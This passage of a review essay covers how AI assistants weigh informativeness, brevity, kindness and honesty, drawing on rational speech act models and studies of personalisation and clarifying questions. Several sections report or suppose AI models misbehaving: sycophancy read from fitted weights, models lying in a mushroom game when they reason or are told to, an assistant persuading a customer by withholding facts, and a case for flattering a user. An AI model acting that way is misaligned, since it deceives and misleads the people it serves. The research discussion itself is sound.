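Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to compare the figures to familiar things, as people do, and to keep its descriptions short. The messages in mixed pairs became as short as those between two people, but accuracy remained significantly lower. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions were brief and very accurate, so a developer who used one copy as the simulated listener for another would have concluded that the short messages worked. In some of the mixed-pair failures, GPT-5 misunderstood the person, but a simulated listener that misunderstands people's descriptions is also a poor guide to what people would understand.

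Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker avoided this problem, since people understood its messages well. This is probably because the listener model was trained on descriptions written by people and stayed fixed while the speaker trained. The speaker could therefore shorten its messages only in ways that the listener could already interpret. If the two had trained together, words could have taken on new meanings between them.

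Agreement between GPT-5 players may not depend on their shared history. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 players with 42 pairs of people in another tangram game. The GPT-5 pairs used about 129 words per round and the people about 21. The researchers also built artificial pairs by matching rounds from two different games in which the players had described the same figure. People's wording overlapped much less in these artificial pairs than in the real ones, because the names belonged to a particular partnership, while GPT-5's overlapped about as much in both. Jones and colleagues suspect that their GPT-5 pairs did build conventions, since accuracy was low at the start. Both interpretations could be right if identical models tend to arrive at the same conventions. Either way, a GPT-5 listener is a poor test of whether a GPT-5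 speaker has adapted to one person.

To make simulated users more lifelike, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train them to write messages that a judge can't tell from a real user's. But without data on how users interpret replies, a simulated novice could write exactly as a real one does and still understand a warning about slow cookers that the real one would misread. *MIMESIS* (2026) notes that chat logs usually lack this information, and adds data in which users reported their reactions.

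An accurate listener model also carries a risk, because an assistant can use it to get a result without informing the listener. Vaduguru and colleagues give the example of a model that quickly persuades a customer to choose a product by withholding something important about it. If success means that the customer chooses the product, this message is both successful and short.

### The maxims as a judge's checklist

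A developer who doesn't trust simulated listeners could instead have a judge apply Grice's maxims directly. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the 12 rules that make up Miehling and colleagues' extended set of maxims. GPT-4o decided which of two replies better satisfied each rule, then chose an overall winner. One rule covers giving enough information and another covers leaving out what is unnecessary, so this method keeps completeness and brevity as separate axes.

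Ramnath and colleagues also tried labelling each turn in the conversation with its dialogue act, which is what the turn does, such as asking a question, thanking or giving feedback. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the reply that the dataset marked as better in conversations with at least four user turns. A pick counted only if GPT-4o made the same choice with the replies in either order, so random guessing would score 25%.

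| Method | Anthropic test set | WildFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 55.7% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Maxims | 49.8% | 62.2% | 69.9% |
| Dialogue acts | 59.8% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| Dialogue acts, with maxims to break ties | 62.6% | 76.9% | 79.1% |

The checklist of maxims did worse than just asking which reply was better. Labelling the dialogue acts helped on two of the three datasets, perhaps because it focused GPT-4o on what the user was trying to do at that point.

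Combining the two methods gave better results than either alone, but part of this gain comes from how Ramnath and colleagues counted ties. They treated a tie as an error, so any way of breaking ties would raise the score, even tossing a coin. On the Anthropic test set, the maxims broke ties in 6.8% of all cases, 2.8% correctly and 4.0% incorrectly. The maxims did better on WildFeedback, where they broke ties correctly in 3.9% of cases and incorrectly in 2.1%.

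The checklist also doesn't cover how to choose between a reply that gives more of the needed information and one that includes less unneeded information. GPT-4o has to weigh the two rules itself, and its weighting is hidden and may vary between conversations, whereas HelpSteer2's fixed penalty for verbosity was crude but public.

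## Kindness, honesty and action as further aims of a cooperative speaker

Apart from saving words, the basic RSA speaker aims only to lead the listener to the right belief. If cooperation involved nothing else, a good enough model of the listener might replace separate scores for helpfulness. But researchers who extend RSA to everyday conversation often add other aims, such as kindness and honesty, and each new aim needs a weight.

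### A speaker with three aims

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, use the example of Bob, who has recited a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann thinks it deserves between zero and three hearts, and Bob has no idea how many. In their model, the utility of a reply w is

U = ω_inf × ln P(hearts | w) + ω_soc × (average number of hearts Bob infers from w) + ω_pres × ln P(φ | w) − cost of w

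The first term is the usual RSA reward for being informative. The second rewards Ann for making Bob think well of his poem, whether or not it is good. The third rewards her for seeming to strike a particular balance between informing Bob and being kind. Bob tries to infer that balance from her reply, and φ is the value she wants him to infer, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The penalty rises with the number of words.

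Some invented numbers show how the first two aims compete. Suppose the poem deserves zero hearts. If Ann says it was terrible, Bob gives zero hearts a probability of 90% and expects 0.1 hearts on average. If she says it wasn't terrible, the figures are 10% and 1.5 hearts, and if she says it was amazing, they are 1% and 2.9 hearts. If we leave out the third aim and the cost, and the other two weights add up to 1, "terrible" is the best reply when the weight on kindness is below 0.61, and "amazing" is best when it is above 0.62. Between those values "not terrible" is best, but by at most 0.02, so even a tiny cost for the extra word would rule it out.

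Ann knows exactly how Bob will take each reply, but whether she should tell him the blunt truth or a white lie depends on how her aims are weighted. The third aim, to appear both kind and honest, gives her a reason to be indirect. If she says "terrible", Bob would suspect that she wasn't trying to be kind, and if she says "amazing", that she may have said it only to be kind. "Not terrible" makes most sense from someone who cares about both kindness and honesty.

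### What people say about a bad poem

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in a preregistered online experiment. In each scenario, participants read Ann's true opinion and whether she wanted to give accurate feedback, to make Bob feel good, or both. They chose her reply by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the poem was bad, they chose more replies with "wasn't" if Ann had both goals than if she had only one.

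The full model explained 97% of the variation in people's choices. This fell to 96% without the social term, 92% without the self-presentation term, and 83% with information alone. A stricter comparison, which penalizes flexible models, favoured the full model over the runner-up by a factor of at least 50,000. Only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when Ann had both goals and the poem deserved zero hearts. Still, the runner-up also includes kindness, as something Ann wants to be seen to have. The experiment is stronger evidence that people have aims beyond informing than that they have exactly these three aims.

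The next table shows the weights that fitted people's choices best.

| Ann's goal | Information | Bob's feelings | Impression | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate feedback | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Make Bob feel good | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Even when Ann's only stated goal was to make Bob feel good, information kept a quarter of the weight.

The good fit doesn't show that people were saving words, because Yoon and colleagues considered only positive values for the penalty on length. The small set of replies also probably made the conflict between truth and kindness look sharper than it is. A real Ann could kindly and truthfully say that she loved a metaphor in the second stanza, though this would take more words and Bob might wrongly conclude that she liked the rest.

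### Fitting the model to language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave similar scenarios to AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one, the model learns how many stars out of five someone's home-baked cake deserves, then picks one of the same eight replies. The researchers then worked out which weights best explained the models' choices. They left out the penalty for longer replies because the models were only choosing from a list.

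When no goal was stated, φ was about 0.23 higher for models that reasoned briefly before answering than for models that didn't, and 0.21 higher for models that reasoned at medium length. The reasoning models behaved more like a speaker who wants to seem informative. But the comparison was between different models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4o, so reasoning may not have caused the difference.

Instructions changed the models' fitted weights similarly across companies, and more sharply than they changed people's. When told to make someone feel good rather than inform them, the models put less weight on information and more on making an impression, and φ moved strongly towards kindness. Their weight on the listener's feelings stayed low. Murthy and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of sycophancy, in which the speaker puts more weight on appearing kind than on how the listener feels.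 They suggest testing this interpretation on models deliberately trained to flatter. The fitted weights are fairly rough, with an average squared error of 0.03 on new answers, compared with 0.06 for weights chosen at random.

Murthy and colleagues also followed two small open models, Qwen and Llama, through eight training runs, using two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgments that emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, led to a higher weight on information. Anthropic's human feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness led to a higher weight on the listener's feelings. The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset, because Qwen put more weight on information than Llama with both. However, each run went through the feedback only once, and longer training might have weakened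 the starting model's influence.

The weights in these tests came from instructions, training data and the choice of starting model. The listener stayed the same, so it could not have caused the weights to change.

### Beliefs and actions

A speaker can also aim to improve what the listener does rather than what she believes. Sumers and colleagues, whose simulations with coloured shapes appeared earlier, compare a belief-oriented speaker, who has the basic RSA aim of giving the listener true beliefs, with an action-oriented speaker, who maximizes

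ln P(listener takes the best action | utterance)

In their street example, the action-oriented speaker would say "Cross after that car passes!" A speaker who wanted the listener to choose well for herself might say "Look both ways!", which would also help at the next street. Simple reference games can't distinguish these aims, because a listener who knows which object the speaker means also knows which one to pick, so the tangram results are consistent with either aim.

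In everyday talk, the listener's purpose often determines how exact a statement should be. A person whose watch reads 3:08 will probably say it is 3:10. Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber argue in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* that the rounded time is easier to process and may serve the listener just as well. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) note in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* that people give the exact time if the listener is setting a watch. This fits the artifact view well, because a speaker who knows the listener's purpose knows what to say.

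*Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) introduces a game in which truth and usefulness are harder to reconcile. A guide helps a tourist choose a mushroom by telling her what one colour or pattern is worth. Red is worth 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a solid pattern 0 and stripes −1. Suppose she can pick a red spotted mushroom (worth 1), a red solid one (worth 0) or a blue striped one (worth −3). She believes whatever the guide says and assumes that any feature he doesn't mention is worth 0. The results below assume she chooses by a softmax rule with the setting from the 2021 simulations.

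| What the guide says | True? | Chance she picks the best mushroom | Average worth of her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is worth 0 | Yes | 33% | −0.67 |
| Spots are worth 1 | Yes | 91% | 0.77 |
| Spots are worth 2 | No | 99.5% | 0.99 |
| Spots are worth 1 and blue is worth −2 | Yes | 95% | 0.95 |

The true statement about red is useless to her, and the exaggeration about spots is the most useful single statement. But the game allows only one statement, and if the guide could make two, as in the last row, the truth would be almost as useful as the exaggeration. The pressure to be brief causes much of the conflict between honesty and usefulness here.

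Sumers and colleagues describe the guide's choice with the utility

U = λ × (average worth of the listener's choice) + (1 − λ) × honesty

where honesty is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. In the example, the exaggeration beats the true statement about spots only if λ is above about 0.90.

In the first of two experiments, people tried to be both truthful and useful. In the second, where the two conflicted, they balanced them by degrees rather than always putting one first. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, part of an online library of formal theories of language, lists the fitted values of λ, the weight people gave to relevance over truth. With neutral instructions, λ was 0.55 when people could choose any statement and 0.75 when they judged statements supplied by the researchers. Instructions that favoured truth lowered these figures to 0.35 and 0.15, and instructions that favoured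 relevance raised them to 0.85 and 0.90.

Linglib presents these results as evidence against relevance theory, which it interprets as predicting that λ equals 1. A relevance theorist could reply that a false belief is not a worthwhile effect, even if it leads to a good choice.

### Honesty against helpfulness in older models

Liu and colleagues gave the mushroom game to language models that are now several generations old. Training on human feedback made two of them more honest and more helpful. For example, the share of Llama 2's statements that were true rose from 41% to 59%, and the share that were helpful rose from 51% to 74%.

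Reasoning before answering often made the weaker models more helpful but less honest. The feedback-trained version of Mixtral told the truth 91% of the time without reasoning and 57% with it, while the share of its statements that were helpful rose from 72% to 83%. Without reasoning, GPT-4 always told the truth and was helpful 90% of the time. This means a statement that was both true and helpful was usually available, and Mixtral's lies were mostly unnecessary.

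In a second test, the models had to make a given statement or stay silent, and many of the statements were false but helpful or true but unhelpful. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned first, 94% of the statements it chose to make were true. When the prompt also told the model to make sure that tourists chose tasty mushrooms, that figure fell to 44% and the fitted weight λ rose from 0.06 to 0.75. That prompt also allowed the model to lie, so the result mainly shows how easily an instruction could change the weight.

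### What knowing the listener leaves open

"It was terrible" and "It was amazing" are both three words long. An assistant that knew Bob perfectly might be sure that three words was the right length and still not know which to say. Full knowledge of the listener could therefore resolve the conflict between informativeness and brevity, but the assistant would still have to decide how much Bob's feelings count against the truth.

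Kindness often takes extra words. Yoon and colleagues point out that "close the window!" could be enough, yet people add "can you please". A rater who scored only conciseness would count those words as unnecessary. The right length for an answer therefore depends partly on the weight given to kindness.

A defender of the artifact view can reply that the listener's wishes also determine these weights. If Bob is about to send his poem to a magazine, he probably wants an accurate opinion. If he wrote it for a birthday and will never show it to anyone else, he may prefer encouragement. On this view, the weights are facts about Bob, like the value he puts on his time, and the only aim of helpfulness is to give him what he wants.

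This would favour the truth for many listeners. Two online experiments with 801 people support the claim in the title of Altay and Mercier's (2020) paper, *Relevance Is Socially Rewarded, But Not at the Price of Accuracy*. The reply is harder to defend when the listener wants to be flattered.

### A listener who wants flattery

A user who asks for short answers can know that they leave things out and still save time. But if Bob asks an assistant to call his poem wonderful regardless of its quality, he has a reason not to believe the praise.

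In the polite-speech model, praise pleases Bob only by changing what he believes about his poem. If he thinks all four ratings, from zero to three hearts, are equally likely before Ann speaks, he expects 1.5 hearts. If he fully trusts her and thinks she saves "amazing" for the best poems, hearing that word raises his estimate to 3. If he thinks there is an even chance that she calls every poem amazing, his estimate rises only to 1.8. If he is sure that she does, it stays at 1.5, so even deserved praise doesn't please him.

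People seem to make allowances of this kind. In two experiments with 626 and 555 participants, *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) found that the conclusions people drew from advice closely matched the predictions of a rational model that accounts for the adviser's motives. Still, some people enjoy compliments they know to be insincere, and the polite-speech model has no term for that pleasure.

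Bob might also want to write better poems next year as well as feel good tonight, and flattery would get in the way of that. Yoon and colleagues suggest that taking the future into account could explain why it is often kind to be informative. In 2021 simulations by Sumers and colleagues, the share of true statements from a speaker who exaggerated to help the listener rose from 36% to 53% when the speaker considered all nine possible options instead of three. For a speaker who always picked the best statement, it rose from 49% to 100%.

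A longer view therefore removes some of the conflict between pleasing Bob and telling him the truth, but it adds another weight, which sets how much the present counts against the future. Bob would have to say how much tonight matters compared with next year, and his answer might change by then. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) includes such a weight in a model of people telling an assistant which flight to book. There it sets how much the speaker cares about getting the right flight now, compared with describing preferences that will help the assistant choose later.

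When the stakes are high enough, the exact weights hardly matter. The novice with the slow cooker may want to hear that her beans will be fine, but she also doesn't want to get ill. Almost any sensible weighting of her wishes favours telling her to boil them first.

The case is harder if Bob has thought about all this, will never write another poem, and still wants to be flattered. If his wishes determine the weights, the assistant should lie to him. Some people would accept that, since the poem is his and the lie harms nobody else. Anyone who rejects it is treating honesty as an aim that doesn't come from the listener. The honesty term in the mushroom game works this way, because it depends only on the statement and the facts, not on the tourist. Other people may also rely on the answer. If Bob sends the praise to a publisher with his poem, it could mislead the publisher, whose interests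 aren't part of a model of Bob.

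## How much an assistant can find out about its listener

If informativeness and brevity conflict mostly because different people need different answers, an assistant can avoid the conflict only by finding out which person it is talking to. In the example of experts and novices, an assistant that knew which of the two it was talking to could beat the best compromise by 0.25. How much of that gain it gets in practice depends on how well people's past behaviour, self-descriptions and replies to questions reveal what they need now.

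### What people say they want and what they reward

PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, links what people say they want from AI with how they score its answers. Participants first rated the importance of seven qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety. They then had about six conversations each. Each conversation began with up to four models answering the same prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 of these scores from 1,396 people.

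The survey had no question about length, but of the 12 features that Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest link with the scores. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for the other features and for which model wrote it. People also judged longer answers more factual and informative, so they may have been rewarding the extra content in those answers.

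Participants' comments predicted how much they rewarded length. Chen and colleagues searched the written feedback on each conversation for requests for shorter or longer answers. In their fitted model, someone who had asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would reward length by 6.16 points less than someone who had made no such requests, enough to cancel the average reward. The gap was still 3.50 points when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Few people were near this extreme. The search found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%, though it missed about four in five requests.

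The relative importance people gave the seven qualities didn't detectably predict how much they rewarded length. People who said they cared more about a quality did, however, give higher scores to models that other participants had found strong on it. But someone who says she wants "factual and informative" answers hasn't said whether she would rather read 40 words or 80.

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a person would score higher. A model fitted to everyone's scores, with no personal information, was right 65.8% of the time. The table shows how much each addition changed its accuracy.

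| Change to the model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the person's written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add which models the person had scored highly before | +0.13 |
| Add the person's own feature weights, estimated from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, in four different ways | −0.23 to +0.02 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
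| Use a better pooled model, still without personal information | +1.11 |

People differed in how much they rewarded length, so the gains weren't small because of uniform preferences. In units of the standard deviation of each person's own scores, the average weight on length was 0.23. This weight had a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, and also 0.17 between conversations with the same person. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, about 9% of people would usually reward shorter answers, and people would do so in about 17% of all conversations.

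Six conversations were too few to identify those people. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weight on length separately from each half of that person's conversations, and the two estimates correlated at only about 0.02. In simulations where people did differ by the fitted amount, the correlation was still only 0.04.

The answers were also short. The models in PRISM had instructions to stay under 50 words, and the median answer had 57. A preference for 80 words over 40 is weak evidence that people would prefer 800 to 400, and current models write very differently from those of 2023.

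### What personalised training gained

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later to compare four assistants without knowing which was which. One was a standard 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers had trained a second on everyone's PRISM preferences, and a third on the same data with a small set of learned inputs for each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

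On a 100-point scale, people rated the model with pooled training 4.33 points higher than the standard model, the personalised model 5.78 points higher, and the model with the written description 3.61 points lower. The personalised model therefore led the pooled one by only about 1.5 points.

Length explains much of that last result. The model with the description wrote the shortest opening answers, averaging 262 characters, against 306 for the standard model and 355 for the two trained ones. The odds that people would choose an answer rose by 57% with each extra 100 characters. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the model with the description was no longer significantly less likely to rank first. This experiment is weak evidence against describing users to an assistant, especially as the models were small and the prompts weren't optimized.

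The gain from personalised training may be small because the pooled model could already learn about people from their prompts. People who want different things often ask for different things, so a model trained on everyone can adapt to a person without knowing who she is. The 1.5 points measure what a personal profile adds to the prompt, which may be much less than full knowledge of the listener would add. Changing tastes probably don't explain the small gain, since 92% of participants agreed that the wishes they had written down two years earlier still held.

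A profile also seems to be a poor stand-in for the person. When GPT-4o was given a participant's profile and the four conversations, it picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own scores matched their first choices 69% of the time.

### Why weak information can be worth nothing

An assistant can learn something about its listener and still have no reason to change its answer. Suppose it guesses whether each person is an expert or a novice, and half of them are experts. The next table uses the earlier values for the short, middling and long answers.

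| How often the guess is right | Best answer after guessing "expert" | Best answer after guessing "novice" | Average worth | Gain over the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Middling | Middling | 0.70 | 0 |
| 60% | Middling | Middling or long | 0.70 | 0 |
| 80% | Short | Long | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 100% | Short | Long | 0.95 | 0.25 |

An assistant that is right 60% of the time about who is an expert beats chance, but it still can't do better than sending everyone the middling answer. Tiny gains from personal profiles are therefore compatible with a large gain from knowing what someone needs, but they don't show that the gain is large. Showing that would take an experiment in which the assistant knows the person's purpose.

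### Stable traits and the needs of the moment

Expertise changes slowly, so it seems useful for an assistant to remember. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, adapted a company's assistant to its users' expertise. Novices got longer answers with step-by-step directions and less jargon, while experts got short, technical ones. Thirteen people took two timed tests about the company's product, one with the adapted assistant and one with the original.

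The novices rated the adapted assistant slightly higher for helpfulness than the unadapted one (3.08 out of 5 versus 2.84), but slightly lower for ease of understanding (3.46 versus 3.61). Li and colleagues suspect that its longer answers overwhelmed novices who had ten minutes for eight questions. The adapted assistant was also slower. When four of the novices later compared pairs of answers with no time limit, they found the adapted assistant's answer more helpful 79% of the time and easier to understand 86% of the time.

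With so few people and comparisons, these results are only suggestive. They are consistent with the novices' knowledge staying the same while the clock made them value their time more, which the RSA model represents as a higher k. An assistant that remembered only that someone was a novice would keep sending her the long answer even when she was short of time.

The query can also be a misleading sign of expertise. Novices in this study often copied the wording of the exam question, so their queries were longer and contained more jargon than the experts' queries. An assistant that judged expertise from the query could have mistaken the novices for experts and given them the answers they were least able to use. Li and colleagues avoided this by inferring expertise from the participants' roles and experience.

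Other features of a request are more informative. In the PRISM data, people rewarded length more when their own prompt was longer. They also rewarded it 1.68 points more per standard deviation in conversations about controversial topics than in those on a topic of their choice. An assistant can learn patterns like these without a profile of anyone.

Remembering a person's habits can even mislead an assistant when that person wants different help in different situations. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark that tests whether assistants learn how someone likes to be helped, such as how long replies should be or when to ask before acting. Its four simulated users, based on sitcom characters with their names removed, react to the assistant over 99 sessions but never name the setting they want. In 18 of the 56 combinations of user and preference,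 the user wants one setting at work and another in personal life. That share comes from television scripts and the researchers' judgement, so it doesn't measure how much real people vary.

Assistants with no memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Assistants that kept a file of notes and read all of it before replying reached 59.2%. Three systems that searched stored material for passages related to the current message stayed at about 50%. Their searches mostly found earlier tasks on the same subject, and found a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 sampled cases.

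The file of notes made assistants less likely to distinguish between work and personal life. When preferences differed between the two, assistants with the notes got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for assistants without any memory. They often applied a preference from one context in the other.

When the researchers told the assistants the right setting, the assistants chose it almost every time but didn't always follow it. For five settings, including "terse", an AI judge gave only 60% of the replies at least 4 out of 5, compared with 95% for the other 25 settings. The assistants tended to add reasons or options that the user didn't want. So some unwanted length remains even when the assistant knows its listener, and better drafting would remove it without losing anything the listener wants.

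### What a question is worth

The most direct way to learn what someone needs now is to ask, and people seem to prefer this. In PRISM-X, participants gave an average acceptability rating of 74 out of 100 to personalisation based on what they had stated or rated, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or demographics.

Pranav M R and colleagues, who trained an assistant to question people about the images they wanted, define the value of a question as

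value = average over possible replies of (best expected result after the reply) − (best expected result without asking)

In the example of experts and novices, asking "Have you done this before?" gains the full 0.25 if everyone replies accurately. Asking is worthwhile only if the burden of reading the question, replying and waiting is smaller than that gain. The gain shrinks when most users are experts, because most replies would then leave the assistant's answer unchanged.

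People weigh questions in a similar way. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 participants to imagine situations such as tending a bar where a customer asks what drinks there are. The menu had either four or eight drinks, half cocktails and half soft drinks. The customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one kind. Participants could list everything, list one kind, or ask which kind the customer wanted.

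To explain the choices, Tsvilodub and colleagues use expected regret, which is how much the best available answer is likely to fall short of what the bartender could say with full information:

expected regret = sum over goals of P(goal) × (worth of the best answer for that goal − worth of the answer given)

This equals the value of a question that always gets an accurate reply. A list of the right kind has a value of 1, and a list of the wrong kind has a value of 0. A complete list always contains what the customer wants but takes longer, and its value in the fitted model is 0.89 for four drinks and 0.68 for eight. These values and the fitted probabilities give the following results.

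| Drinks on the menu | What the customer wants | Best answer without asking | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Fairly clear | List everything | 0.11 |
| Four | Unclear | List everything | 0.11 |
| Eight | Fairly clear | List the likelier kind | 0.17 |
| Eight | Unclear | List everything | 0.32 |

With eight drinks, participants asked more often when the customer's wishes were unclear. With four, uncertainty made them more likely to list everything instead. In a second experiment, people rated a question as more likely when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

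The bar example supports both sides of the dispute. A bartender who doesn't know what the customer wants has to choose between a complete list and a short one, but once he knows, a short list can tell her everything she needs. The conflict across listeners disappears when the listener's needs are known, as the artifact view predicts. But when Tsvilodub and colleagues removed the cost of the complete list from the model, it fitted people's choices significantly worse. Since several tests of the RSA model found no need for a cost term, this is better evidence that people count length itself against a reply, though participants picked replies from a list and never had to say them aloud.

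### What asking costs

Answering a question takes time, and being asked one can also change how carefully people read what follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The assistant's answers were all about 200 words long, and two of the three that each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would arrive after the deadline.

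| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reviewing each answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Few participants found the questions an effort, and answering them helped, since participants then made fewer requests for options that suited them better. But they also missed or tolerated more mistakes. When the mistake was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, people accepted the assistant's answer 60% of the time, compared with 43% when it was in another part. The experiment can't show whether the questions or the tailored answers caused this, because people who got one always got the other.

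A developer who measured only satisfaction would see the benefit of asking but miss this drawback. How much it matters depends partly on how often the assistant is wrong. If one answer in 20 were flawed and the effect stayed the same, asking would lead people to accept a flawed answer in about 0.65% more cases. That increase may be negligible when someone is choosing earbuds, but not when they are deciding on a dose of medicine.

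Questions about different tasks also compete for a person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers assistants working on several tasks for the same person. If an assistant searches longer for a missing fact on one task instead of asking her, she is free to help with another.

An assistant can sometimes do better by answering first and letting the person correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much each question would improve the result and how much it would burden the user. In a test of household planning, the method satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, asking first was often not worthwhile by the method's estimates.

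The example of experts and novices shows why. If the assistant asks everyone a question, and each question lowers the result by c, the average is 0.95 − c. If it sends everyone the short answer and novices reply that they need more, and each such correction lowers the result by d, the average is 0.95 − d/2, because only half of the people reply. Answering first is better unless a correction lowers the result by more than twice as much as a question.

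This works only if novices notice that they need more. The novice with the slow cooker has no reason to think that "Soak overnight, then cook for about an hour and a half" leaves anything out, so she won't ask. The assistant has to ask what she is cooking the beans in, or warn everyone about slow cookers. The warning is one sentence, and an experienced cook can probably read it faster than he could answer the question.
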